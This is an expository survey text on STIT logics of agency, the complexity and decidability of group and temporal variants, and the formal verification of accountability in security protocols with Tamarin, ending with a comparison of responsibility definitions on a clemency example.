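The logician Ming Xu gave the first complete set of axioms for individual agents. His system contains the axioms of S5, the modal logic of equivalence relations, for □ and for each [i]. It also contains □φ → [i]φ, along with an axiom for independence:

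(◇[1]φ₁ ∧ … ∧ ◇[n]φₙ) → ◇([1]φ₁ ∧ … ∧ [n]φₙ)

If each agent could see to something, then all of them could do so at once. Balbiani, Herzig and Troquard (2007), in *Alternative axiomatics and complexity of deliberative STIT theories*, replace this axiom with a simpler one. Let ⟨i⟩φ stand for ¬[i]¬φ, which means that i's choice leaves φ possible. The new axiom is

◇φ → ⟨k⟩ ⋀ { ⟨i⟩φ : i ≠ k }

Suppose the actual world is 11 and φ is true only in 00. With A as agent k, the axiom requires a world where A acts as it does in 11 and B acts as it does in 00. World 10 meets this requirement because it lies in A's current cell and B's cell at 10 contains 00.

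If there are at least two agents, one can reach every world by changing agent 1's choice and then agent 2's. □φ is therefore equivalent to [1][2]φ, so the logic doesn't need □ as a separate operator. The remaining axioms are those of S5 for each agent and one about the order of the agents' operators. Balbiani and colleagues use this system to show that satisfiability is NP-complete for one agent and NEXPTIME-complete for two or more.

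The upper bound for several agents comes from filtration, which shrinks a model without changing the truth of a given formula φ or its subformulas. Filtration takes any model in which φ is true at some world and merges all worlds that agree on every subformula of φ. Two merged worlds are in the same cell for agent i if they agree on every subformula of the form [i]ψ. The new model is still independent because the old one had a world for every combination of choices.

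A formula of length n has at most n subformulas, so at most 2ⁿ worlds remain. An algorithm can therefore guess a model with at most 2ⁿ worlds and run the labelling procedure on it, which puts the problem in NEXPTIME.

With a single agent, far fewer worlds are enough. The model needs one world for each possibility that the formula requires and, within each chosen cell, one world for each possibility that the formula requires there. The number of worlds is then at most quadratic in the length of the formula, so the algorithm only has to guess a small model. This reduction does not work with two agents, because each new choice must combine with every choice of the other agent. Each combination needs a world, and that world may add further requirements.

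Balbiani and colleagues prove hardness by observing that STIT with two agents has the same valid formulas as S5 × S5, the product of two copies of S5. The product's models are grids, in which one operator covers all the worlds in a row and the other all the worlds in a column. Maarten Marx had already proved that satisfiability for this product is NEXPTIME-hard. Intuitively, a short formula can describe a grid large enough to record an exponentially long computation. The result also holds for more agents because giving each additional agent only one choice turns any two-agent model into a model for more agents.

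These results also hold for the deliberative operator. Replacing it with [i]φ ∧ ¬□φ writes φ twice, so a formula with many nested operators would grow exponentially. Balbiani and colleagues avoid this by giving each subformula a new propositional variable and adding a condition that defines the variable. The length of the translated formula is then at most quadratic in the length of the original.

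### Searching for a proof instead of a model

Filtration determines the complexity, but a program that checked all models of exponential size would be impractical. Proof search instead starts from the formula and applies logical rules backwards, trying to reduce it to trivial cases. Heinrich Wansing and Cédric Dégremont each developed a complete method of this kind for the deliberative operator, but Balbiani and colleagues point out that neither method guarantees that the search will stop.

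In *Automating Agential Reasoning* (2019), Tim Lyon and Kees van Berkel gave proof-search procedures that always terminate. If the search finds no proof, the procedure uses the failed attempt to build a model in which the formula is false, so the user gets a reason for either answer. The procedures handle only a restricted language, and the 2019 guarantee covers only a single agent. Lyon and van Berkel later extended the procedures to several agents and to obligations, but not to groups.

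### Why groups make satisfiability undecidable

Herzig and Schwarzentruber prove that no algorithm can decide satisfiability for group STIT with three or more agents. This is because a group's cell is the intersection of its members' cells.

We can picture the worlds of a three-agent model as the points of a cube, with each agent's choice fixing one coordinate. Agent 1's cell is a flat slice through the cube where the first coordinate is constant. The cell of {1, 2} is the line where a slice for agent 1 meets a slice for agent 2, and only agent 3's choice varies along it. Likewise, only agent 2's choice varies along the cells of {1, 3}, and only agent 1's along the cells of {2, 3}. The three pairs therefore allow a formula to move along each axis separately.

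The logic with one such operator per axis is S5³, the product of three copies of S5, which Roger Maddux proved undecidable. With three agents, individual operators don't cause this problem because they only cover whole slices. With two agents, each individual's cell is already a line, so that case matches the decidable product S5 × S5.

The reduction replaces the operator for axis i with [Agt∖{i}], the operator for everyone except agent i. There is one complication. In a STIT model, the agents' joint choice may leave several worlds open, whereas a point in the cube is a single world. Herzig and Schwarzentruber therefore add the condition

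□ ⋀ { [Agt]p ↔ p : p occurs in φ }

This forces all the worlds that a joint choice leaves open to agree on every variable in φ, so one can merge them into a single point. The original formula is satisfiable in a cube if and only if its translation and this condition are satisfiable together in a STIT model. An algorithm that decides satisfiability for group STIT would therefore also decide it for S5³, which is undecidable.

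The reduction works for three or more agents. Some later papers, including those by Grossi and colleagues and by Schwarzentruber and Semmling, give the condition as "more than" or "greater than" three, but the theorem also covers exactly three. With two agents, the only groups are the empty group, the two individuals and the pair, and satisfiability remains NEXPTIME-complete.

Filtration does not work here because some satisfiable formulas have no finite model. Schwarzentruber and Semmling cite an example by Agi Kurucz with only four propositional variables. Herzig and Schwarzentruber also prove that with three or more agents, no finite set of axioms can generate all the valid formulas by the standard rules.

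A computer can still list the valid formulas, because the conditions on STIT models can be expressed in first-order logic. A program that works through the list will eventually find any contradiction in a set of principles about group responsibility, but it may run forever if the principles are consistent. This limitation does not apply to checking whether a formula holds in a given finite model.

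### Allowing fewer groups

One way to make the problem decidable again is to limit which groups can appear in a formula.

| Groups that formulas may mention | Complexity of satisfiability |
|---|---|
| Individuals, with only one agent | NP-complete |
| Individuals, with two or more agents | NEXPTIME-complete |
| Individuals and the group of all agents, with two or more agents | NEXPTIME-complete |
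| Nested groups, with a fixed number of agents | NP-complete |
| Nested groups, with any number of agents | PSPACE-complete |
| All groups, with three or more agents | undecidable |

Groups are nested if, for any two of them, one contains the other, as with {A}, {A, B} and {A, B, C}. This suits an organisation in which each level includes the one below it, but not the river with three factories, where the minimal coalitions that can save the fish are {A, B} and {A, C}. Neither contains the other, so they can't both appear in the same formula of the nested language.

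Herzig and Schwarzentruber conjecture that satisfiability is undecidable whenever the language has three groups that, together with their pairwise intersections, form six different sets. The groups {1, 2}, {1, 3} and {2, 3} meet this condition, because their intersections are {1}, {2} and {3}. A language with only the groups {A, B}, {A, C} and {A} does not, and the conjecture implies that its satisfiability problem is decidable in nondeterministic exponential time.

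There is also a philosophical reason to allow fewer groups. In *Fixing Group STIT*, Khaitovich (2023) objects that not every set of agents is a collective, just as not every combination of individual actions is a collective act. If the logic allowed only collectives, the number of groups might be small enough to make it decidable. But this would require a criterion for which sets of agents are collectives, and the agents' choices alone do not provide one.

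### Allowing simpler formulas

Schwarzentruber and Semmling keep all the groups but restrict how formulas combine the operators. A see-to-it statement has the form [J]χ, where χ is a plain fact such as "the fish are dead". A can-statement has the form ◇ψ, where ψ combines see-to-it statements. Formulas have at most two layers of operators, so a group can see to facts but not to other agents' choices. It then matters where negation may appear.

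| Negation allowed | Fixed number of agents | Any number of agents |
|---|---|---|
| Outside can-statements only | NP-complete | NP-hard and coNP-hard, in NEXPTIME |
| Inside can-statements only | NP-complete | NP-hard and coNP-hard, in Sigma-3 |
| Both | undecidable with four or more agents | undecidable |

Both of the decidable languages include the formulas for having seen to an outcome and for having been able to prevent it. They differ on statements about the absence of responsibility. Consider "the fish died, and neither factory could have prevented it":

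dead ∧ ¬◇[A]¬dead ∧ ¬◇[B]¬dead

Here the negations are outside the can-statements. In "the fish could die without either factory seeing to it", they are inside:

◇([{A, B}]dead ∧ ¬[A]dead ∧ ¬[B]dead)

An algorithm can decide whether either statement, or any other formula of its kind, is satisfiable. If a language allows both kinds in the same formula, no algorithm can decide satisfiability for all of its formulas, although many individual ones may be easy to decide. Schwarzentruber and Semmling suggest using SAT solvers for the NP-complete cases.

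### Limiting the number of choices

Grossi and colleagues keep the full group language and limit the number of choices each agent has. If no agent has more than 2ᵐ choices, m propositional variables per agent are enough to number the choices in binary. Each factory needs one variable, which is true if the factory pollutes. A formula then ensures that every combination of values occurs in some world, so the agents' choices are independent.

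The statement [J]φ now means that φ is true in every world that agrees with the actual one on the variables of J's members. One can translate this into S5 with a single operator by writing out all the possible values of these variables. Satisfiability for S5 is in NP and the translation may be exponentially longer than the original, so satisfiability for group STIT with limited choices is in NEXPTIME. If the numbers of agents and choices are both fixed, the translation has polynomial length and satisfiability is in NP.

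For individual agents, if m is the length of the formula, limiting each agent to 2ᵐ choices does not affect satisfiability, because the model obtained by filtration never needs more choices. For groups, the limit can matter, because a formula that needs infinitely many worlds may be satisfiable in general but not with 2ᵐ choices per agent, whatever m is. An engineer may not mind, since agents in real systems usually have a known, finite list of moves, but a philosopher who wants to know whether a principle holds for all possible agents gets only a partial answer.

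### Adding time

So far each agent has made only one choice. *Concurrent Game Structures for Temporal STIT Logic* (Boudou and Lorini, 2018) extends the language with the operators X ("next") and U ("until") and interprets it over concurrent game structures, the models used for ATL. Formulas are evaluated on traces, which are infinite sequences of states and joint actions. Two traces are equivalent for a group J if they start in the same state and the members of J make the same first move in both. The formula [J]φ is true on a trace if φ is true on every trace equivalent to it for J. The formula □φ is true on a trace if φ is true on every trace that starts in the same state.

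The STIT operator depends only on an agent's first move, so it differs from ATL over longer periods. In the train game, the controller can keep the train out of the gate forever by denying every request. But by denying the first request, it does not see to it that the train stays out forever, because in some traces that begin with this denial, another request follows and the controller grants it. STIT leaves open the agent's own later choices as well as everyone else's, so one denial cannot guarantee what a policy of denying every request would.

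Adding time does not make group STIT decidable. Boudou and Lorini show that satisfiability is undecidable with three or more agents, even if no group has more than two members. They reduce the problem without time to the one with time by replacing each variable p with X p, because in a concurrent game structure the agents' current choices can affect the facts in the next state but not those in the current one.

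They therefore restrict the language to individual agents and prove that satisfiability is complete for doubly exponential time. CTL*, the branching-time logic they extend, has the same complexity, so adding the operators for individual agency does not increase it. If X is the only temporal operator, the problem is NEXPTIME-complete, as it is with no temporal operators.

The proof uses tree automata, which are machines that read infinite trees and accept or reject them. If a formula is satisfiable, it has a model in the shape of a tree. Boudou and Lorini label each node of this tree with a small STIT model that shows which subformulas are true on each of the traces starting there. They build one automaton to check that the labels fit the branches of the tree, and two more to check that the temporal formulas come true when they should, for example that ψ eventually holds whenever "φ until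 ψ" does. The product of the three accepts exactly the trees that correspond to models of the formula, so the formula is satisfiable if and only if this automaton accepts some tree. The automaton has doubly exponentially many states, and a known algorithm can check in doubly exponential time whether it accepts any tree.

Besides groups, Boudou and Lorini give up continuous time, because the automata need a definite next moment. They leave model checking for later work. Model checking their language is PSPACE-hard, because the language contains CTL*, for which model checking is PSPACE-complete.

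### Adding obligations

To judge responsibility, one may also need to know what an agent was supposed to do. Rong and Ding (2025), in *A discrete-time temporal deontic STIT logic based on interpreted systems*, add an operator Oᵢ for the duties of each agent i to a language with X and U. At each stage of a history, some of the agent's possible actions are allowed, and at least one always is. The formula Oᵢφ is true if φ holds whenever i takes an allowed action. A factory's failure to protect the fish as it should then has the formula

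O_A[A]¬dead ∧ ¬[A]¬dead

If the law forbids polluting, this is true of A both in world 11, where the fish die, and in world 10, where they survive only because B did not pollute.

An agent's duties at a given stage do not depend on what anyone does at that stage, but actions can change later duties. Rong and Ding use this to express legal powers as the legal theorist Wesley Hohfeld described them. Suppose b offers to sell a phone to a. By accepting, a can bring it about that a must pay and b must hand over the phone:

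◇[a] X (O_a[a]paid ∧ O_b[b]delivered)

With U, the language can also express duties that last until some event, such as a borrower's duty to pay interest until the loan is repaid.

The only groups in the language are individual agents and the group of all agents. A formula may require that all the agents together determine something that no single agent does. Rong and Ding show that adding a hidden component to each agent's action can always meet such a requirement. For example, with two agents and k possible outcomes, each agent picks a number from 0 to k − 1, and the remainder when the sum is divided by k selects the outcome. The two choices together determine the outcome, though neither rules out any outcome by itself.

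Rong and Ding give a complete set of axioms and use filtration to prove that the logic is decidable. To preserve the relations between choices and moments, they merge two worlds only if the worlds agree on the relevant formulas and have the same range of alternatives. A range of alternatives is a set of sets of formulas, so the number of merged worlds can be doubly exponential in the length of the formula. Trying all models up to this size takes doubly exponential memory, which puts satisfiability in 2-EXPSPACE. Rong and Ding call this upper bound very rough and expect that automata like those of Boudou and Lorini would show the problem to be complete for doubly exponential time, but they do not prove it.

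The logic also does not determine which actions are allowed, so the modeller has to supply the norms. No axiom links an agent's duties at one stage to its duties at the next, so a duty persists only if a formula explicitly requires it to.

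## Responsibility as breaking a security protocol's rules

A security protocol provides the norms that the modeller has to supply in a logic of obligations. It prescribes which messages each party should send, and when, so that some goal holds even if an attacker interferes. Many protocols depend on a party that everyone has to trust, such as a notary, an authority that issues digital certificates or an office that counts votes. Accountability replaces part of this trust with evidence. If the goal fails, a judge should be able to name the parties whose rule-breaking was enough to make it fail, without naming anyone who followed the rules.

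In *Accountability*, Kuesters, Truderung and Vogt (2010) proposed a definition of accountability that applies to many kinds of protocol. They also defined verifiability, which requires only that someone can detect when a protocol fails to achieve its goal, and proved that it is a restricted form of accountability. They applied their definitions to protocols for signing contracts, voting and holding auctions, found that one was unusable in practice, and proposed a repair that gives it a reasonable level of accountability.

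### Which rule-breakers to name

A judge cannot name everyone who broke the rules, because some deviations leave no evidence. Two parties might exchange secrets over a private channel, for example. Other deviations are visible but do no harm. Kuesters and colleagues therefore let the analyst write a policy about whom the judge must name. A policy has the form

α ⇒ p₁ | … | pₙ

and requires that whenever a run of the protocol has the property α, the verdict implies at least one of the statements p₁ to pₙ.

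In *Accountability in the Decentralised-Adversary Setting*, Künnemann, Garg and Backes (2021) object that such policies work poorly when there are several culprits. Suppose A and B can each defeat the goal alone, the log always shows who did so, and α is true whenever the goal fails. The policy α ⇒ A ∧ B is unfair if only one of them cheated. The policy α ⇒ A | B allows the judge to name only A even if both cheated. The analyst can instead write one condition for runs in which A cheated and another for runs in which B did. But these conditions already contain the judge's method for finding culprits, so they can't independently test it.

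Künnemann, Esiyok and Backes (2018), in *Automated Verification of Accountability in Security Protocols*, define the correct verdict in terms of causes. A set of parties S caused a violation if it meets three conditions:

1. The violation occurred, and the parties in S broke the rules.
2. The same violation would still have occurred if all the other rule-breakers had followed the rules.
3. No smaller set inside S meets the first two conditions.

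Suppose a law forbids polluting the river and both factories pollute. If the fish die only when both factories pollute, neither factory's deviation is enough to kill them, so the only cause is {A, B} and the two are jointly responsible. If either factory's pollutant is enough to kill the fish, {A} and {B} are separate causes and each factory is independently responsible. The but-for test from the section on actual causes gives the opposite pattern because it identifies necessary acts instead of sufficient ones.

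### Verdicts and verdict functions

A trace is the record of events in one run of a protocol. In the model of Künnemann, Esiyok and Backes, a single adversary controls the network and can corrupt parties, which means that it learns their secret keys and can act in their names. A corrupted party may still behave exactly as the rules require. For a trace t and a goal φ, the correct verdict is

apv(t) = { S : t violates φ, and S is a minimal set for which some trace t′ has r(t, t′), corrupted(t′) = S, and t′ violates φ }

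The name apv stands for "a posteriori verdict". The relation r determines which alternative traces t′ are relevant to t. At a minimum, every party corrupted in t′ must also be corrupted in t. The verdict is a set of sets, and it is empty exactly when the goal was met.

In one example, a trusted monitor at a hospital carries out and logs any doctor-signed request for a patient's file. Doctors should not normally open the files of other doctors' patients, but blocking these exceptional requests could be dangerous in an emergency. The goal φ is that no exceptional request goes through. Suppose the adversary corrupts three doctors and uses the keys of D₁ and D₂ to sign exceptional requests. The correct verdict is {{D₁}, {D₂}}, which leaves out the third doctor, whose key the adversary never used.

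Computing this verdict directly requires full knowledge of what happened, which a judge does not have. A verdict function instead computes a verdict from the evidence the protocol leaves behind. It provides accountability for φ if verdict(t) = apv(t) for every trace t the protocol can produce. In the hospital example, the function only has to name each doctor whose signature appears on an exceptional request in the log.

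Some protocols have no correct verdict function. In the Whodunit protocol, S sends a value to A and to a trusted party J, and A should forward the value to J. If J receives two different values, either A altered the value or S sent different ones, and J cannot tell which. The verdict {{S}, {A}} would not express this uncertainty, because it means that both deviated and that either deviation was enough. Requiring S to sign the value and A to forward the signature solves the problem, because two different values then prove that S cheated.

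The verdict can also depend on the relation r. Suppose the hospital adds a second procedure, in which a doctor signs an exceptional request and the chief of medicine approves it. D₁ and the chief C use this procedure to open a file. If r allows any trace without additional corrupted parties, the correct verdict is {{D₁}}, because D₁ could have used the old procedure alone. But D₁ actually used the new procedure with C, so Künnemann and colleagues also define a stricter relation, under which trusted parties must follow the same branches of their programs in both traces. The monitor handles the two procedures in different branches, so the verdict becomes {{D₁, C}}. They acknowledge that causation researchers disagree on which alternatives should count.

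### Checking a verdict function with Tamarin

Tamarin is a program that proves properties of security protocols or finds attacks on them. The user describes the protocol as rules that add and remove facts, such as "B is waiting for a reply". The adversary can read, block and forge messages but cannot break the cryptography. Tamarin searches backwards from a violation of the property for a run of the protocol that leads to it. Such a run is an attack. If Tamarin rules out every possible run, the property holds for any number of simultaneous sessions.

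Tamarin can check whether all traces have a property or whether some trace does. Accountability is more complicated because it compares each trace with alternatives. Künnemann and colleagues solve this by breaking it down into several properties of single traces. The user writes the verdict function as a list of cases, each of which pairs a kind of trace with a verdict. For a hospital with one doctor, the most important properties are:

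- An adversary with the doctor's key can get an exceptional request through.
- An adversary without the key cannot.
- If an exceptional request goes through, the log contains the doctor's signature on it.
- The log contains such a signature only if the doctor is corrupted.

Künnemann and colleagues prove that the full list of properties is equivalent to accountability. For the stricter relation, Tamarin also has to compare the branches taken in two traces. To make this possible, they join the two traces into one long trace and mark the branches with special events.

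The list of cases must name the parties and cover every combination of culprits. If n parties can each cheat alone, there are 2ⁿ combinations. Such a list is impractical for a protocol that anyone can join.

### Case tests

*Verifying Accountability for Unbounded Sets of Participants* (Morio and Künnemann, 2020) replaces the list with case tests. These adapt an idea from *Automated Analysis of Accountability* (Bruni, Giustolisi and Schürmann, 2017), which gives each party its own test. Tests for individual parties can show that A is to blame and that B is to blame, but not that the two are to blame only together.

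A case test is a statement about a trace with at least one free variable, and each free variable stands for a party to blame. Morio and Künnemann illustrate this with a company database. A manager can sign a request for access alone, while employees need two signatures. The goal φ is that nobody leaks data. There are two ways to leak data, so there are two case tests:

τ₁(m) = ∃ data, i: LeakManager(m, data) at time i

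τ₂(e₁, e₂) = ∃ data, i: LeakEmployees(e₁, e₂, data) at time i

A test τ matches a trace t if replacing its free variables with actual parties makes it true. If ρ is such a replacement and fv(τ)ρ is the set of parties it puts in, the verdict function is

verdict(t) = { fv(τ)ρ : τ is one of the case tests and τρ is true of t }

Suppose managers M₁ and M₂ each leak data, and so does every pair from the employees E₁, E₂ and E₃. Then τ₁ matches twice and τ₂ three times, and the verdict is

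{{M₁}, {M₂}, {E₁, E₂}, {E₂, E₃}, {E₁, E₃}}.

The same two tests work for any number of managers and employees.

Each match represents a separate violation. Morio and Künnemann therefore count t′ as a relevant alternative to t if it has at least one match, has no matches that t lacks, and has no additional corrupted parties. This prevents a judge from excusing two employees on the grounds that one of them could have caused a different kind of leak alone.

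### From one accountability lemma to thirteen ordinary ones

In Tamarin, a lemma is a property for the program to prove. Morio and Künnemann add a new kind, the accountability lemma, which lists the case tests and the goal. For the database, it has the form

lemma no_leak: manager_test, employee_test account for "φ"

Tamarin translates this into ordinary lemmas of seven kinds. It generates one verif_empty lemma for the whole set of tests and one lemma of each of the other six kinds for each test. With n tests there are 6n + 1 lemmas, so the database, which has two tests, has 13.

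| Lemma | What it states | Meaning for the employees' test |
|---|---|---|
| suff | In some trace, this test has the only match, and no party outside the match is corrupted. | Two corrupt employees can leak data without anyone else's help. |
| verif_empty | If no test matches, φ holds. | There is no third way to leak data. |
| verif_nonempty | If this test matches, φ fails. | The test never reports a leak that did not happen. |
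| min | No test matches a strict subset of the parties in the same trace. | The verdict never contains both a pair and one of its members. |
| uniq | Every party in a match is corrupted. | The test never blames an honest employee. |
| inj | Different variables always stand for different parties. | The two signatures come from two people. |
| single | In some trace, this test has the only match. | A leak by one pair can occur without any other leak. |

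The verif lemmas are trivial here because φ is the property that no leak event of either kind occurs. In the hospital, the goal concerns the requests that go through, while the evidence is in the log. There, verif_empty is the claim that no exceptional request can go through without a signed log entry, and whether it holds depends on how the monitor works.

The other lemmas can reveal mistakes in the tests. Suppose P is both a manager and an employee. If P leaks one file alone and another together with E, the verdict contains both {P} and {P, E}, and min fails. The user can fix this by preventing the employees' test from matching when the managers' test already blames one of the pair. If the database accepts two signatures from the same employee, inj fails, and the user needs a separate test for that case. If every leak by a pair appears in the trace in both orders, as (E₁, E₂) and (E₂, E₁),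 single fails. The user can correct this by making the test match only one order.

### The replacement property

The definition of accountability requires that, for every trace in which the verdict blames a set of parties, there is a relevant alternative in which those same parties cause the violation by themselves. Tamarin cannot check this directly because a statement of the form "for every trace there is another trace" is not a property of single traces. The suff lemma is weaker and establishes only that one suitable trace exists for each test. In the database example, Tamarin might find a trace in which E₃ and E₄ leak data by themselves, although the actual culprits were E₁ and E₂.

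The replacement property closes this gap. Suppose a test τ matches a trace t with parties ρ, and the only match of another trace t′ is τ with parties ρ′. Under the property, there is then a trace t″ whose only match is τ with parties ρ. Its corrupted parties are those of t′, with each party in ρ′ replaced by the corresponding party in ρ. In the example, replacing E₃ with E₁ and E₄ with E₂ turns the trace that Tamarin found into the one the definition requires. The inj lemma ensures that this replacement is well defined. Without it, both variables could stand for E₃ in t′, and it would be unclear whether to replace E₃ with E₁ or E₂.

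The property holds if the protocol treats all names alike, so that consistently renaming the parties in a possible trace always produces another possible trace. Users can usually confirm this by checking that the protocol's rules never mention a particular party by name. Morio and Künnemann did so by hand in their case studies.

They prove that if all the generated lemmas and the replacement property hold, the verdict function provides accountability. If verif_empty, verif_nonempty, min or uniq fails, the verdict function does not provide accountability. If suff fails, we can conclude this only if single holds. A failure of inj or single may just mean that the user should rewrite a test.

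### Proofs and attacks in the case studies

Künnemann and colleagues tested the earlier method on a laptop-class processor with 8 GB of memory. The table gives a selection of their results.

| Protocol | Result | Lemmas | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital monitor, first design | attack | 17 | 5 s |
| Hospital monitor, repaired | proved | 17 | 3 s |
| Whodunit without signatures | attack | 16 | 395 s |
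| Whodunit with signatures | proved | 8 | 112 s |
| Certificate Transparency, extended model | proved | 21 | 50 s |
| OCSP stapling, trusted responder | proved | 7 | 945 s |
| OCSP stapling, untrusted responder | attack | 7 | 12 s |
| Accountable Algorithms, first repair | proved | 27 | 5,792 s |
| Accountable Algorithms, second repair | proved | 27 | 2,047 s |

The flaws in the first hospital design were unintentional. Two kinds of request looked too similar, and the chief's approval referred to a request number instead of the request itself. A corrupt doctor could therefore obtain approval for one action and attach it to another, and the judge would then blame an honest chief. The repaired design labels each kind of message and includes the full request in the approval.

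Certificate Transparency is a system of public logs for the certificates that identify websites. The model has one authority that issues certificates, one that keeps the log, and two honest auditors. The issuer is accountable if a certificate in the log was not honestly registered, and the log keeper is accountable if it shows the two auditors different entries. Tamarin proved accountability for each authority separately and for both at once. Judging the issuer, though, requires access to its registration data.

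OCSP stapling lets a website show visitors a recent signed statement that its certificate is still valid. It is meant to ensure that when a visitor accepts a certificate, its secret key had not leaked before the time stamped on the statement. Künnemann and colleagues assume that a website revokes its certificate whenever it gives away the key. They used Tamarin to prove accountability, provided that the responder, which signs the statements, is honest. A dishonest responder can declare a revoked certificate valid, and the verdict function then fails.

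The most demanding case was Accountable Algorithms, a protocol that Joshua Kroll designed for authorities that make automated decisions. A tax authority, for example, applies a secret policy y to a person's data x and returns the result z = f(x, y). It commits to y in advance, so it cannot change the policy later or use different policies for different people. It also publishes a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that the result is correct without revealing x or y.

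Kroll's informal analysis considered only cheating by the authority. Later researchers found that anyone could falsely accuse the authority. Künnemann and colleagues added signatures and made the person who supplies x commit to it, so that neither side can lie about what the person submitted. Tamarin proved that both the authority and the person are accountable in each of two repaired versions. The judge takes no part in the protocol, so a journalist who receives a complaint can repeat the judgement. But accountability does not allow a verdict against anyone if the goal was met, so if the log is unusable or inconsistent with the complaint, the judge needs an outside way to check whether the result was correct.

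Morio and Künnemann extended the models of Certificate Transparency, Whodunit with signatures, and OCSP stapling to allow any number of parties. Tamarin reached the same results as before, in under a minute each.

They also studied mix networks, which hide who sent which message. Senders wrap their messages in layers of encryption, and each server removes one layer and shuffles the messages before passing them on. In one version, senders can check every stage and prove which server failed to output the right message. If each sender blames only the first such server, Tamarin proves accountability for networks of up to five servers. If senders blame every server whose output is wrong, uniq fails with two or more servers. When a dishonest server changes a message, the honest servers after it also produce the wrong output, and the senders blame them too.

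The mix networks show how much case tests help. For the version in which senders blame only the first server, Morio and Künnemann compared their method with an explicit list of cases, but they had to limit the list to a single session.

| Servers | Lemmas with a case test | Time | Lemmas with a list of cases | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 7 | 124 s | 17 | 133 s |
| 3 | 7 | 1,373 s | 46 | 2,146 s |
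| 4 | 7 | 14,178 s | 149 | 23,827 s |
| 5 | 7 | 134,160 s | 544 | out of memory |

With case tests, the number of lemmas stays the same, but each additional server still makes the proof take about ten times as long, because Tamarin has more possible runs to search. The proof for five servers took about 37 hours. The five servers are roles within one session, and any number of parties can fill them over any number of sessions. Adding parties to a single role takes much less time. In the voting protocol MixVote, where the vote-counting server can be dishonest, Tamarin proved two accountability lemmas for any number of such servers in 6 seconds. With the list of cases, Tamarin took 2,721 seconds for three servers and ran out of memory for four.

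### When the proof search does not end

No algorithm can decide for every protocol whether it has a given property, because the number of sessions is unlimited. Any result Tamarin returns is correct, but it may search forever or run out of memory before returning one. Compiling accountability into ordinary lemmas does not avoid this, since verifying each lemma is an instance of the same undecidable problem.

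Users can guide Tamarin's search by stating helping lemmas, which are intermediate facts that Tamarin proves before using them in the main proof. A wrong lemma therefore cannot lead to a false proof. Künnemann and colleagues needed three helping lemmas for OCSP stapling. To speed up the proof for Accountable Algorithms, they added one stating that looking up the same entry in the log always gives the same result.

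Changing the model can help even more. The original model of OCSP stapling had a separate clock process that issued timestamps. Morio and Künnemann rewrote the model directly in Tamarin's rules with a simpler representation of time. The new model needed no helper lemmas, and the proof with a trusted responder was about a hundred times faster.

Few researchers have used these tools for accountability. Tudorache, Kurtev and van den Brand (2026), in *Bridging Theory and Practice*, reviewed 53 studies from 2022 to early 2025 that used Tamarin or ProVerif, another automatic protocol verifier. Among the properties checked, authentication occurred 38 times, confidentiality 35 times and accountability only 7 times. They suggest that accountability takes more work because the user has to model the evidence and the judge as well as the messages. Their collection of example models for both tools may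 make this easier.

The tool ProVerif is generally more automatic than Tamarin, and it has built-in support for checking whether an attacker can tell two situations apart, which is useful for privacy. According to Tudorache and colleagues, Tamarin has better support for information that several parties can read and change, such as a log.

For complex protocols, another option is to prove the parts secure separately. *AUC* (Graf, Küsters and Rausch, 2022) adds accountability to universal composability, a framework for combining and reusing such proofs.

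### When one party provokes another

The methods so far assume that a single adversary controls every dishonest party. Künnemann, Garg and Backes show that if dishonest parties can make their own decisions and communicate privately, full accountability is impossible for any realistic protocol.

Suppose A can defeat the goal alone but waits for B to send the private message "go". If B had followed the rules, A would not have attacked, so the cause is {A, B}. If A had attacked without waiting, the cause would be {A}. A judge who cannot see private messages has the same evidence in both cases, so no verdict function can be right in both. A could also falsely claim that B provoked the attack.

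This problem disappears with a single adversary, because the model cannot express one dishonest party waiting for a signal from another. Künnemann, Garg and Backes prove that accountability in this setting is equivalent to accountability before a judge who assumes that dishonest parties ran programs without "if" statements. Such a judge never blames a party that followed the rules, and blames at least one party for every violation. But the verdict may leave out a party that encouraged the others. Künnemann, Garg and Backes consider this acceptable if the purpose is deterrence, but advise more caution in court, where the damages can depend on the number of wrongdoers.

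### The need for written rules

The main limitation of this approach is that it needs a written rule of correct behaviour for every party. If no rule limits pollution, neither factory has deviated, so the definition gives no reason to blame either for the dead fish. The rules may also be inadequate. If all parties follow them and the goal still fails, the correct verdict is {∅}, which means the violation required no deviation. Morio and Künnemann regard this as a sign that either the protocol or the goal is badly defined.

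Künnemann, Garg and Backes argue that causation alone cannot identify misbehaviour. For example, an attack may depend on a public key that a key server sent to the attacker. Sending the key was one of the causes of the attack, but it was harmless in itself and was what the server was supposed to do. Without a description of correct behaviour, one cannot distinguish the server from the attacker. A party that breaks the protocol's rules is responsible only if its deviation was part of a sufficient cause.

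This is a good defence for security protocols, because engineers have to specify each party's behaviour anyway. It is weaker for the factories, because someone first has to decide how much pollution to allow, and that decision may largely settle who is responsible.

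## Where the definitions disagree about the same event

People who agree on every fact about an event can still disagree about who was responsible for it, because they may be using different definitions. Jiang and Naumov discuss one such case. In many US states, a death row prisoner can ask for clemency, and the prisoner lives only if both a clemency board and the governor support the request. Suppose both refuse, the prisoner dies, and a DNA test later shows they were innocent.

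| | Governor grants | Governor refuses |
|---|---|---|
| **Board supports** | prisoner lives | prisoner dies |
| **Board refuses** | prisoner dies | prisoner dies |

In the two-factory example, the fish die only if both factories pollute, so either factory can save them by refusing to pollute. This reverses many of the verdicts about responsibility.

### The clemency case under each definition

Assume first that the board and the governor decide at the same time.

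Under the **power to prevent** definition, neither the board nor the governor is individually responsible for the prisoner's death, because neither can guarantee survival alone. The governor can refuse a request the board supports, and if the board refuses, the prisoner dies whatever the governor does. They can guarantee survival together by both agreeing, so the only minimal coalition is {board, governor}.

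**Seeing to it.** The board's refusal leaves two worlds open, one where the governor grants clemency and one where the governor refuses. The prisoner dies in both but could have lived if the board had chosen differently, so [board]dead ∧ ¬□dead is true. The same formula holds for the governor. Each therefore saw to it that the prisoner died, although neither alone could have prevented it. *Computational Grounding of Responsibility Attribution and Anticipation in LTLf* (2024) calls making an outcome happen "active responsibility" and letting it happen "passive responsibility". In these terms, both are actively but not passively responsible.

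Let S be 1 if the board supports the request and G be 1 if the governor grants it. The prisoner lives if S ∧ G is 1 and dies otherwise, and in fact both variables are 0. Under the modified Halpern-Pearl definition of actual cause, G must keep its actual value when one tests S alone, so changing S to 1 does not save the prisoner. Changing both variables does, so the two refusals together are the cause and each is part of it. Under the original definition, one may first set G to 1. The prisoner then lives if S is 1 and dies if S is 0, so the board's refusal is a cause by itself. This test required one change, to G, so the board's degree of responsibility is 1/(1 + 1) = 1/2. The governor's degree is also 1/2.

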